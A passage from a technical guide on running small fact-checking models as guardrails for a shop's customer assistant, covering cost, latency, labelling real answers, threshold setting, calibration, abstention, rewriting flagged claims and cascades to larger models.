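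The saving from using a small model depends partly on what the operator asks for. Li and colleagues found that Jev cost $0.044 per thousand judgments and Astra cost $12.18, a 277-fold difference, probably in part because Astra had to write out a probability for every possible label. The saving is much smaller if the operator would otherwise use a cheap general model. In the same test, GPT-4.1 mini cost $0.39 per thousand judgments, about nine times as much as Jev, and had a median delay of 0.55 seconds.

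Frontier models are hard to justify for routine checks because checking an answer with one can cost more than producing it. At Astra's prices, reading 1,000 tokens and writing a 300-token answer costs 2.5 cents. Checking ten claims in that answer would add about 0.05 cents with Jev and 8.9 cents with Astra, which is more than three times the cost of the answer itself.

Running a checker on a rented GPU is cheap only if the GPU is busy. At *MiniCheck*'s rate of $0.80 an hour, a GPU costs $19.20 a day, which would buy about 400,000 checks from Jev. A shop that sends 1,000 replies a day with five claims each would pay Jev only about 24 cents a day. Renting a GPU makes more sense for a very busy service, or for a bank that can't send its documents to another company. A small shop that wants to keep its data in-house could use one of the smallest encoders, which run on an ordinary processor.

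### Batching and reusing the document

A GPU can process several inputs together in a batch, so it fetches the model's parameters only once for all of them. The GPU then spends less time waiting for data, though it still performs the same number of operations. A service can batch the ten claims in an answer. A busy service can also combine claims from different customers, but the first request may then have to wait for others to arrive.

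A model with high throughput can therefore still keep a user waiting. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested a small model that looks for malicious instructions in retrieved text. A single request took a median of 404 milliseconds, mostly because the model wrote a rationale of about 36 words before its verdict. In batches of 32, it averaged 37 milliseconds per item, but the whole batch took about 1.2 seconds, and a user whose request was in it might have to wait that long. A user's wait may likewise be longer than RAGulator's and LettuceDetect's per-second speeds suggest.

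Checking ten claims against one policy also repeats work, because the checker rereads the policy for each claim. A decoder-only model such as Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B can avoid this if the document comes before the claim. Its calculations for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the software can store the results for the document and reuse them for every claim. Suppose the document has 970 tokens and each claim has 30. Ten separate checks process 10,000 tokens, but with reuse they process 970 + 10 × 30, or 1,270. The 7.7-billion-parameter checker would then need about 2.0 × 10¹³ operations instead of 1.5 × 10¹⁴, which is not much more than MiniCheck-FT5 needs without reuse.

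Encoders can't save work this way, because their calculations for the document also depend on the claim. But an encoder can read the whole answer at once, as LettuceDetect does.

A general model can also judge all the claims in one request. *MiniCheck* tried this on summaries of meetings and interviews by giving GPT-4 the document and the full summary and asking for a verdict on every sentence. The cost fell from $16.70 to $6.72, and balanced accuracy changed by less than one point on each dataset. Both methods depend on the claims having the same reference, so they save little if the software searches for separate evidence for each claim.

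### Checking while the answer is being written

The checker can judge each sentence while the generating model writes the next one. If the checker keeps up, only the check on the last sentence adds to the wait.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) measured this kind of overlap with safety guardrails that ran on a second GPU while a model wrote a 200-token answer. Every guardrail finished before the answer did, so none added any delay. They still used computing power and memory, and one took up about 140 gigabytes on the second GPU. A fact-checker adds at least a little delay, because it can't check the last sentence until that sentence is written. Models running side by side can also slow each other down. In *Grounding Probes*, running two detectors together took 1.33 times as long as running the slower one alone.

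The operator also has to decide when the customer sees each sentence. If the software shows it immediately, she may read a false promise of a refund before the checker flags it. Holding each sentence until it passes prevents this, but it slightly delays the first sentence. Either way, the software may check a sentence too early. "You can return any item within 30 days" is wrong on its own, but it might be fine if the next sentence is "The only exception is sale items." The software could wait for one more sentence before it acts on a flag.

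*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tries to catch errors even sooner by judging every token as it appears. It tested several detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, 943 of which contained a hallucination. With strict limits on false alarms, two of the simpler detectors missed most of the errors and flagged the rest about 14 to 36 tokens after they began. The sentence would often be finished by then, so a shop probably loses little by waiting for complete sentences.

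### A delay budget for one answer

Checking against verified facts also requires a search, which takes more than half of VeriFastScore's 23 seconds. Searching a small store of verified facts on the shop's own server should be much faster than searching the web. The software can also search for evidence on one sentence while the generating model writes the next.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) estimates that a chatbot's language model typically takes 300 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond. Suppose the shop's assistant takes 2,000 milliseconds to write ten sentences, or 200 per sentence, and each sentence contains one claim. A single check takes 200 milliseconds, the figure for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Suppose also that a batch of ten checks takes 400 milliseconds and a search of the shop's approved terms takes 100.

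| When the software checks | Wait after the last word |
|---|---|
| After the answer is complete, one claim at a time | 10 × 200 = 2,000 ms |
| After the answer is complete, all ten claims in a batch | 400 ms |
| As each sentence is finished | 200 ms |
| As each sentence is finished, with a search for each | 100 + 200 = 300 ms |

The slowest arrangement doubles the customer's wait from two seconds to four. The last one, checking during writing, adds just 15 percent, even with the searches, but only if the checker keeps up with the writing. If each check took 250 milliseconds instead of 200, the checker would fall further behind with every sentence, and the wait after the last word, without searches, would grow from 200 to 700 milliseconds. The software could avoid this by checking two sentences together whenever it falls behind.

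Median times also understate the wait, because an answer is delayed until its slowest check finishes. Suppose the shop sends all ten claims to Jev at once. In Li and colleagues' test, 95 percent of Jev's responses arrived within 240 milliseconds. If the delays are independent, all ten will arrive within that time for only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of answers. The same calculation for Astra gives a 40 percent chance of waiting more than 3.86 seconds. The shop should base its time budget on slow responses and set a limit after which the software stops waiting and treats the claim as unchecked.

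## Testing on your own data and setting the threshold

Benchmark scores can help an operator shortlist checkers, but a shop that uses one on refund replies has to test it on those replies to find out whether it more often passes unsupported claims or flags supported ones.

The test has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of real answers from the logs, each with the exact reference that the checker received.
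2. Have at least two people label every claim as supported or unsupported by that reference, without seeing the checker's score.
3. Measure how often the labellers agree, and settle their disagreements.
4. Divide the answers into two parts, and set the threshold on the first.
5. Run the checker once on the second part. Report its false-verification rate and its false-alarm rate (the share of supported claims it flags), each with a margin of error.
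6. Repeat the test when the generating model, the checker or the documents change.

In step 4, claims that share a document should go into the same part, or the second part will be too similar to the first. The second part also can't be used for any adjustments, because tuning and testing on the same claims inflates the results. In one experiment by Do Rosario and Atef, it inflated them by 1.72 points. Hobbs and Hinson froze their system before its first test claim and ran the test only once.

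### Labelling real answers

Planting errors in good replies saves time, but planted errors are often much easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to detect hallucinations. Its F1 score was 99.6 percent on HaluEval, where a language model had written wrong answers on request, but 67.1 and 66.3 percent on two sets of naturally occurring errors.

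People also find this work hard. Chen and colleagues gave 18 annotators two rounds of training. A single annotator was then right about 77 percent of the time, and two who agreed were right 89 percent of the time. The researchers therefore started with two labels per sentence. They added two more if the first pair disagreed, and another two if there was still no clear majority, which put most of the effort into the difficult sentences.

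The instructions have to tell labellers to judge from the reference alone. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) instead passes an answer if its specific claims are factually correct. A labeller following that rule would accept the true but unsupported statement that customers can exchange sale items, and the shop would count the checker's correct flag as a false alarm.

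Two annotators for that benchmark gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers, or 90.3 percent. Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The benchmark's labellers agreed on 90.3 percent of claims, with a kappa of 0.808, which implies chance agreement of about 50 percent. Chance agreement is much higher when unsupported claims are rare. If two labellers each marked 8 percent of claims as unsupported at random, they would agree on 85 percent of them, and 90.3 percent agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.34. A shop that sees 90 percent agreement on its refund replies may therefore still have labellers who rarely flag the same errors.

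Labelling the data with a language model is cheaper but can badly distort the results. Chen and colleagues tested a detector built on a large language model against labels that a large language model had produced from another prompt. The detector's F1 score was 92.9 percent against those labels but 69.2 percent against human labels. The detector and the labeller probably made many of the same mistakes, which were then counted as correct.

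A model can still help people find their own labelling mistakes. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people reviewed cases where language models disagreed with the original human labels, and they sided with the models in most of them. Seo and colleagues also found labelling mistakes in published benchmarks. The shop should have someone recheck the claims where the checker and the labellers disagree, and also some where they agree, because if only disagreements are rechecked, every correction will favour the checker.

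### How many claims to label

The false-verification rate depends only on the unsupported claims, so these determine the size of the sample. For a rate near p and a margin of d either way, with 95 percent confidence, the number needed is about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a rate near 15 percent and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 / 0.0025, or 196 unsupported claims. If 8 percent of the shop's claims are unsupported, it has to label 196 / 0.08 = 2,450 claims to find that many. A random draw won't contain exactly 8 percent, so 2,500 is a sensible target. At *MiniCheck*'s labeling speed of 100 seconds per example, this takes one person about 70 hours. Having two people label every claim doubles the total.

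| Margin of error | Unsupported claims needed | Claims to label at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49 | about 600 |
| 5 points | 196 | about 2,500 |
| 3 points | 545 | about 6,800 |

These numbers cover only the test part, and setting the threshold takes more. They are also correct only if errors are independent, but errors within one answer tend to occur together, so the real margin of error is wider. The shop can account for this by recalculating the rate on many random draws of whole answers and measuring how much it varies.

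About 2,300 of the 2,500 labels are for supported claims, so they add little to the estimate of the false-verification rate. They are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 7 percent to within about one point, but few operators need that much precision when the false-verification rate is uncertain by five points.

### Finding the rare errors with fewer labels

The operator can use the checker's scores to choose which claims to label. In stratified sampling, the operator groups the claims by score, labels a random sample from each group, and weights each label by the number of claims it represents. In this invented example, the shop has logged 10,000 claims and uses a threshold of 0.5.

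| Score | Claims in the log | Labelled | Unsupported among them | Weight | Estimated unsupported in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5, flagged | 1,200 | 240 | 136 | 5 | 680 |
| 0.5 to 0.9, passed | 1,300 | 520 | 30 | 2.5 | 75 |
| Above 0.9, passed | 7,500 | 1,000 | 6 | 7.5 | 45 |

The checker passed an estimated 75 + 45 = 120 of 800 unsupported claims, a false-verification rate of 15 percent. Without the weights, the shop would have counted 36 passed claims out of 172 and reported 21 percent. The sample takes 1,760 labels, which saves nearly 30 percent of the labeling work, and has a margin of error of about 5 points.

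Some errors have high scores, and finding them takes many labels, which limits the saving. Labeling only the flagged claims would take less work, but it wouldn't reveal any errors the model failed to flag.

A poor checker makes the weighted estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people decide the labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), which proposes the method for social media posts, explains this for classifiers.

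Sampling can also favour the claims most likely to be wrong within each group. A claim with five times the usual chance of selection then counts one-fifth as much in the estimate. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) used this method to estimate how often classifiers were wrong. On handwritten digits, where about 1 percent of the outputs were wrong, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On credit records, where errors were much more common, labels chosen this way were only about 1.4 times as informative as random ones.

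Weights can't correct for claims that had no chance of being selected. Chen and colleagues kept only questions where one model's answer shared few words with the correct answer, because they expected more errors there. In the finished dataset, 35 percent of the answers contained hallucinations. The researchers acknowledge that this filter may leave out subtle errors in answers that look right, although detectors did about equally well at different levels of overlap. The risk is greater for a shop, because its checker may miss those same errors. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found that checkers tested on summaries and long answers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source.

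### Why most flags can be wrong

Hobbs and Hinson's full system raised more false alarms than correct flags on RAGTruth, and so did one of their decision models when they tested it alone. It kept 92.7 percent of the 15,102 supported claims and caught 78.9 percent of the 1,269 unsupported ones. In numbers of claims, it

- kept 14,000 supported claims and flagged 1,102;
- caught 1,001 unsupported claims and passed 268.

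The checker flagged 2,103 claims, and 1,001 of those flags (about 48 percent) were correct, so a staff member reviewing them would find that more than half of the flagged claims were fine. The checker was still useful, because unsupported claims fell from 7.8 percent of all claims to 1.9 percent of those it passed.

The table applies the same two rates to other shares of unsupported claims.

| Unsupported before checking | Flags that are correct | Unsupported among passed claims |
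|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 18.5% |
| 20% | 73% | 5.4% |
| 7.8% | 48% | 1.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 0.5% |

So if the shop improves its assistant, the checker's flags will become less reliable even though the checker hasn't changed. Staff may think the checker is broken.

The same effect appears wherever errors are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for false citations in papers. If 2 percent of the citations were false, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false alarms. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) used Jev to find bad practices in software automation files. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad cases, 88 percent of Jev's flags were correct. At the same error rates, about 46 percent would be correct if one case in ten were bad. A test set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims can measure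 the two error rates, but the share of correct flags has to be calculated using the proportion of unsupported claims in real traffic.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

How many false alarms are worth raising to stop one error depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a claim is supported, C_miss the cost of passing an unsupported claim and C_alarm the cost of flagging a supported one. Passing the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of p × C_alarm. Passing is cheaper when

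p > C_miss / (C_miss + C_alarm)

Suppose a false promise costs the shop £45 on average and a false alarm costs £5 in staff time. The threshold is then 45 / (45 + 5), or 0.9. A claim with exactly that probability costs £4.50 on average whichever way the shop decides. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) defines the best threshold as this point of equal cost. The common default of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes cost the same.

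The rule also shows why a checker can be worth running even when most of its flags are wrong. At these prices, the decision model's 268 misses and 1,102 false alarms on RAGTruth would cost £17,570, compared with £57,105 for passing every claim unchecked and £75,510 for flagging every claim.

The rule works only if p is a real probability for the shop's own claims. A score that is accurate on a balanced test set is too low for traffic in which most claims are supported. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, explains how to adjust for this. The operator multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by the factor by which the ratio of supported to unsupported claims changes from the test set to the shop's traffic. In RAGTruth, supported claims outnumber unsupported ones by 11.9 to 1. At that ratio, the shop's threshold of 0.9 would correspond to a score of 0.43 from a balanced set, because odds of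 about 0.75 become about 9 when multiplied by 11.9. This adjustment assumes that the supported and unsupported claims are otherwise like those in the test set.

An operator who doesn't trust the scores as probabilities can set the threshold by counting errors. For every possible threshold, the shop multiplies the number of misses in the first part of its data by nine and adds the number of false alarms, then picks the threshold with the lowest total. If it used stratified sampling, it has to use weighted counts. LLM-AggreFact recommends exploring tuned thresholds in practice.

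Choosing a cutoff by counting needs plenty of data because the cutoff with the lowest total can change depending on which claims are used. Using a different part of their 495 claims each time, do Rosario and Atef repeatedly chose a confidence cutoff for sending claims to a larger model. In 669 of 1,000 attempts, they chose a cutoff that would send 17 percent of the claims, and in 253 they chose one that would send 65 percent.

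Scores from hosted models also vary slightly between runs. Subramanian sent 50 requests to Jev twice, and its probabilities changed by 0.014 on average and by up to 0.07. A claim close to the threshold could therefore pass on one run and fail on the next. There is little point in choosing between thresholds of 0.90 and 0.91.

### Checking and correcting the scores

To measure calibration, the operator divides the labelled claims into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its claims that are supported. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. Do Rosario and Atef found an error of 9.9 percentage points for Jev with ten groups and 10.7 with fifteen, so the result depends partly on the number of groups.

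The average also doesn't show where the scores are wrong. Among claims that Jev scored at about 0.05, 29 percent were supported. This doesn't matter to a shop with a threshold of 0.9, because it would flag a claim at either 0.05 or 0.29. It would matter to an operator for whom a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, because their threshold would be 0.2. The more serious problem for the shop is that Jev's scores between 0.92 and 0.98 were too high, so some of the claims that just pass are riskier than the cost rule assumes.

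A model that is well calibrated on one task may not be on another. Subramanian measured a calibration error of only 1.9 points for a newer version of Jev that chose the better of two responses. In *HalluScan* (2026), an entailment-based detector had an error of 36.8 points. It put 74 percent of its scores between 0.9 and 1.0, whether or not the text contained a hallucination, so a threshold of 0.9 would do little to separate hallucinated text from accurate text.

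An operator with labelled claims can correct the scores, and there are two common methods. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

corrected p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

and chooses a and b to match the labels. Isotonic regression makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, except that a higher score can't have a lower probability. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it works. The software sorts the claims by score and merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order. Suppose that 29 percent of the claims scored around 0.05 are supported, but only 25 percent of an equally large group scored around 0.15. The software merges the two, and any new claim in that range gets 27 percent.

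Isotonic regression can fit irregular patterns, but it is also more likely to fit chance variation in a small sample. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Platt scaling reduced a verifier's calibration error to 6.0 points, while isotonic regression left it at 8.8. With a few hundred labelled claims, Platt scaling is probably the safer choice. The operator should fit either method on the first part of the data and measure the remaining error on the second.

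Platt scaling and isotonic regression don't help a checker that ranks claims badly. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) points out that Platt scaling doesn't change the order of the scores, and isotonic regression barely changes it. If a false promise about a clearance jacket scores higher than a correct statement about opening hours, it will still score higher after the correction.

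### What abstaining buys

A checker can pass claims with very high scores, flag those with very low ones, and leave the rest undecided. This helps only if the checker is less confident when it is wrong, which is a different ability from ranking claims.

Do Rosario and Atef measured both abilities for Jev. Given a random supported claim and a random unsupported one, Jev scored the supported claim higher 86.8 percent of the time. They defined Jev's confidence as the distance of its score from 0.5, so scores of 0.02 and 0.98 count as equally confident. When they compared a correct verdict with a mistake, the correct verdict had the higher confidence only 72.2 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent in both tests. Ten of Jev's mistakes had the maximum possible confidence, so no confidence cutoff could catch them.

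Subramanian found that Jev and Decider scored between 71 and 90 percent on tasks where models judge other models' responses, so how well they judge varies a lot by task.

Even the weaker signal is useful. The table shows the results as Do Rosario and Atef raised the minimum confidence for Jev to give a verdict.

| Claims decided | Unsupported claims passed | Passed claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|
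| 100% | 23.2% | 84.1% |
| 82.8% | 18.7% | 87.4% |
| 55.8% | 10.7% | 91.3% |
| 48.7% | 7.2% | 93.5% |
| 35.2% | 2.1% | 97.1% |

The fall from 23.2 to 2.1 percent overstates the improvement, because each rate covers only the claims that Jev decided. The published rates imply that Jev decided about 95 of the 198 unsupported claims at the strictest setting and passed two of them. With only two mistakes, the true rate could easily be three times as high. The researchers also measured these rates on the same claims they used to explore the settings.

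The other 103 or so unsupported claims were still undecided. If the software passed every undecided claim, more than half of all the unsupported claims would reach the user. If it blocked them all, only about 67 of the 297 supported claims would get through. Abstaining is therefore useful only if something better than the checker, such as a person or a larger model, can decide the remaining 65 percent of claims.

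### When to repeat the test

Between tests, the shop can watch the share of claims that the checker passes, but that share is a biased measure of how often the assistant is right. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the checker's two known rates to correct it:

supported share = (share passed + share caught − 1) / (share kept + share caught − 1)

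On RAGTruth, Hobbs and Hinson's decision model passed 87.2 percent of the claims, which would suggest that 12.8 percent were unsupported. The formula gives the share of supported claims as (0.872 + 0.789 − 1) / (0.927 + 0.789 − 1), or about 92.2 percent, which matches the human labels.

It matches because both rates come from the same claims. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the mix of supported and unsupported claims changes, as long as the two rates stay the same. Godbole and Jia's results suggest that the rates often change when the generating model does. They measured Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rates on one model's answers and used them to correct the estimated error rates of five other models. On one set of news summaries, the estimates were off by an average of 3.9 points without the correction and 15.3 points with it. The correction made the estimates worse on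 three of the four sets they tried.

The results were especially bad when they measured the checker's rates on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that made the fewest errors. Its answers contained too few unsupported claims to measure how often the checker caught them, and the average error on the same summaries rose to 65.6 points. A shop that has moved to a more accurate assistant has the same problem and will need to label more claims than it did for the old one.

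Changes in the material can matter as much as changes in the model. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, Jev's false-alarm rate rose from 9.5 percent on the benchmark to 14.9 percent on files from real projects. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of labelled examples for several generating models without a specific justification.

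The shop should therefore retest when it replaces the assistant's model, updates the checker or adds a new kind of document, such as the terms for a loyalty scheme. Changing the refund period from 30 days to 14 shouldn't require a full test if the checker reads the period from the policy, but a few claims about the new rule are still worth checking. Labelling about 600 randomly chosen claims would be enough to detect a large drop in performance, and the shop could then decide whether to label the full 2,500.

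## Acting on the verdict: correcting, blocking or asking a larger model

An operator also has to decide when the check runs and what happens after a flag. The software can check, before the generating model writes anything, whether the documents contain enough information to answer the question, or it can check the finished answer.

### Checking before the answer

Suppose a customer asks whether the shop delivers to Ireland, and the search returns only the refund policy. The assistant may invent a delivery rule. A checker could flag the invented rule afterwards, but the software could also detect that the policy doesn't cover delivery before the assistant answers, and not ask it for an answer.

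In *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025) trained small encoders to predict whether a document contains enough information to answer a question. The table gives plain accuracy on two sets of questions about passages (SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA) and two document-search sets (TREC-COVID and Touché).

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TREC-COVID | Touché |
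|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base, trained | 86.4% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained | 90.2% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 81.9% | 79.4% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 91.1% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 95.5% | 98.1% | 76.1% | 84.9% |

Both encoders beat the prompted Llama model on all four sets, but GPT-4o did much better than either encoder on the questions about passages. The paper claims that encoders need up to 1,000 times less computation per check. Its own operation counts imply about 15 to 50 times less than Llama 8B, which is still a large saving.

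A false alarm at this stage blocks a question that the documents could have answered. This does little harm if the software searches again with different wording, but more if it immediately tells the customer that it can't help.

This check can't replace the later one. The refund policy contains the answer to the question about the jacket, so the early check would let it through, but the assistant could still write that "any item" qualifies. Abbes and colleagues also tested only single documents. The shop's Gold membership rule is spread over two pages, and an encoder that reads them separately might reject both.

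### What to do with a flagged claim

Once an answer exists, the software can respond to a flag in five main ways.

| Response | If the flag is correct | If it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | The error disappears, perhaps along with the answer to the question | The customer loses a correct statement, and the rest may mislead her |
| Rewrite the sentence | The customer gets a correct answer if the reference contains one | The customer waits longer, and a correct statement may become vague or wrong |
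| Add a warning | The customer sees the error with a caution beside it | She doubts a correct statement and may ignore later warnings |
| Refuse to answer | No error arrives | She loses the whole answer |
| Send it to a person | Staff correct the error | Staff time is wasted and the customer waits |

Deleting a wrongly flagged sentence can turn a good answer into a bad one, even though deletion looks like the mildest response. Suppose the assistant writes, "You can return jackets within 30 days. Sale jackets are the exception." If the checker wrongly flags the second sentence and the software deletes it, a customer with a sale jacket will expect a refund.

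Checking the shortened answer again may not help, because models are poor at detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models as judges of clinical notes that left out important facts. Five kinds of remedy failed to make the models detect omissions reliably in single notes. The paper instead tries to turn each possible omission into something a judge can look for. The shop could do the same by requiring every answer about refunds to mention sale items, and checking for that statement separately.

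Refusing to answer lets fewer hallucinations through but also withholds many good answers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) simulated a system that withholds the half of its answers with the least support. The share of answers without hallucinations rose from 65.1 percent of all answers to 76.0 percent of those it kept. Out of 100 answers, the system would therefore withhold about 27 good ones and 23 bad ones, and 12 bad ones would still get through.

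A warning leaves the decision to the customer, who usually knows less about the policy than the shop does. Some products instead put a green check mark beside verified answers. According to Do Rosario and Atef, such a product loses trust with every error it misses, because it has marked a false statement as verified.

### Rewriting with the flag as feedback

To correct an answer, the software sends the generating model the flagged sentence, the relevant passage and, if the checker provides one, the reason for the flag. The model writes a new version, which the checker then judges. For the refund claim, the reason might be that the policy excludes sale items, and the model could change "any item" to "any full-price item".

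*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested this method on explanations of Formula 1 race strategy. A program used fixed text patterns to extract claims, such as the lap on which a driver stopped for tyres, and compared them with official timing data. It then gave the model feedback on which claims were wrong and which relevant facts were missing, repeating this for a few rounds. With GPT-5.4 mini, precision (the share of extracted claims that the data supported) rose from 0.640 to 0.881.

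That is a large gain, but deleting unsupported claims can raise precision without correcting any of them. If 16 of an answer's 25 claims are supported, its precision is 0.64, and deleting seven of the nine unsupported claims raises it to 0.89. Santillana's feedback also included requests for missing facts, which should discourage deletion, but the paper doesn't report how many relevant facts the rewritten answers covered. The starting figure is also uncertain, because another table gives the same model a precision of 0.742 with the same type of extraction.

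Coverage matters because a cautious model can look accurate while leaving out relevant facts. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of the six frontier models tested, at 0.89, but stated only 46 percent of the relevant facts. When Santillana told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average coverage in English fell from 60 to 47 percent. Feedback can instead name the missing facts, but this requires a complete list of what the answer should contain. The timing data provided such a list. A shop could write one for refunds, but not for every question a customer might ask.

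The program also missed types of errors it wasn't built to extract. One model's explanation named Verstappen as a driver's teammate and credited him with a swing in the championship, although neither detail was in the model's data. The explanation still received a perfect score. Since the same kind of program supplied both the feedback and the score, the gain doesn't show whether rewriting reduced errors outside the categories the program checks.

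A small checker makes mistakes that a comparison with timing data doesn't, and each rewrite gives it another chance to make one. Suppose a checker accepts 23 percent of unsupported claims, and the model writes the same false promise three times in different words. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one version is 1 − 0.77³, or about 54 percent. The shop should therefore allow only one or two rewrites before it refuses to answer or sends the question to staff.

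### Asking a larger model about doubtful claims

Before acting on a verdict, the software can ask for a second opinion. In a cascade, a cheap checker handles every claim and passes the doubtful ones to a costlier model. Do Rosario and Atef built one from Jev and GPT-6 Astra:

1. Jev reads the claim and the document and returns the probability that the claim is supported.
2. The software uses the probability of Jev's verdict as its confidence, so a score of 0.08 gives a confidence of 0.92.
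3. If the confidence reaches the cutoff, Jev's verdict stands.
4. Otherwise, the software sends the same claim and document to Astra, and Astra's verdict replaces Jev's.

They simulated this with the verdicts both models had already given on the 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. They repeatedly chose the cutoff on four-fifths of the claims and applied it to the rest. The last row of the table is a hypothetical cascade that sends Astra exactly the claims Jev gets wrong.

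| Arrangement | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Claims sent to Astra | Cost per thousand claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.2% | None | $0.048 |
| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.2% | 29.9% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone | 73.83% | 14.1% | All | $8.93 |
| Perfect routing | 82.91% | 12.1% | 20.2% | $1.60 |

The cascade cost about a third as much as Astra alone and was about as accurate, although the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 3.9 points worse to 4.2 points better. It passed more unsupported claims than Astra, because Jev still decided 70 percent of the cases. Compared with Jev alone, it cost 61 times as much for a gain of 0.83 points, which could easily be chance.

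Do Rosario and Atef also tested whether Jev's confidence helped choose which claims to send to Astra. Sending a random 30.9 percent of the claims cost $2.81 per thousand and scored 73.36 percent, which was also statistically indistinguishable from Astra alone. The saving therefore came from using Astra less often. Choosing by confidence beat random choice by 0.65 to 2.51 points at all six escalation rates tested, but at five of them the difference was within the range of random draws.

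Escalating by confidence also stopped few more errors than escalating at random would. It passed 19.2 percent of unsupported claims, while random escalation at the same rate would be expected to pass about 20.4 percent, based on the two models' separate rates, a difference of about two claims in 198.

Choosing the cutoff on the claims used for scoring added the 1.72 points mentioned earlier and also made the cascade look cheaper. It appeared to reach 75.82 percent at $1.62 per thousand, little more than half its real cost. An operator reading a vendor's figures for a cascade should ask what data the vendor used to choose the cutoff.

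Perfect routing would beat Jev alone by 9.6 points while using Astra for only a fifth of the claims, so there is room for improvement. No real system can route perfectly, because that requires knowing which of Jev's verdicts are wrong. Even perfect routing would leave errors on the claims that both models misjudge.

### Why other cascades did better

Li and colleagues had better results with the same pair of models. They fixed the cutoff in advance and had the cascade pick the better response in each of 1,610 pairs. It sent 31 percent of the pairs to Astra, scored 0.9 points higher than Astra alone and cost 41 percent as much. In a live run on 510 of these pairs, the cascade's median decision took 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for Astra.

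Subramanian tested a cascade in which either Jev or Perplexity's Decider judged items first and sent some of them to a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, a test of whether responses follow instructions, the cascade matched Opus's score of 91.7 percent while sending it only 17 percent of the items. On JudgeBench, Opus scored 94.4 percent, while the cascade scored 92.3 percent when it sent Opus 60 percent of the items and 91.5 percent when it sent 41 percent.

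A simple formula helps explain why results differ:

gain over the small checker = share escalated × (larger model's accuracy − small checker's accuracy)

In Li and colleagues' pooled data, Jev's confidence was below 0.9 on 23 percent of items. Astra was right on 75.0 percent of these and Jev on 67.7 percent, so escalating them to Astra would raise overall accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points. On the remaining items, Jev scored 94.7 percent and Astra 94.4 percent, so there was no reason to pay for Astra.

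The larger model can outperform the small checker on escalated items for two reasons. The small checker may be less confident when it is wrong, so the cascade escalates the items it is likely to get wrong, or the larger model may be much better on the whole set. The table shows how often Jev was more confident in the correct verdict when the researchers compared one correct verdict with one mistaken one.

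| Test | Correct verdict had higher confidence | Astra's overall lead |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact claims | 72% | 0.6 points |
| RewardBench pairs | 88% | 0.0 points |
| JudgeBench pairs | 73% | 14.6 points |

On RewardBench, Jev and Astra were equally accurate, but Jev detected its errors well. On JudgeBench, Jev detected its errors no better than on LLM-AggreFact, but Astra was so much stronger that the cascade still closed 94 percent of the gap between the two models. Do Rosario and Atef's cascade had neither advantage. When the two models disagreed, Jev was right slightly more often than Astra, so escalation could easily replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

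These more favourable results may not carry over to a fact-checking guardrail. Most items were comparisons of two responses, and Jev judged each pair in both orders, which gives a more reliable measure of confidence than judging a single claim. Jev's confidence is also less useful when a wrong answer is written more elaborately than the right one. On general responses with no reference, Jev's confidence identified its errors no better than chance.

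An operator can find out which case applies by labelling some real claims and running both models on them. Li and colleagues found that about 100 labels can be enough to set a cutoff if the operator chooses it cautiously. Choosing the cutoff with the best estimated result had about a 45 percent risk of losing more than two points of accuracy compared with Astra. Requiring the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval to be acceptable cut that risk to about 5 percent. But the cautious rule may escalate many more claims. On two new sets of pairs, the cascade matched Astra's accuracy exactly, but it sent Astra 74 percent of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

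### When models make the same mistakes

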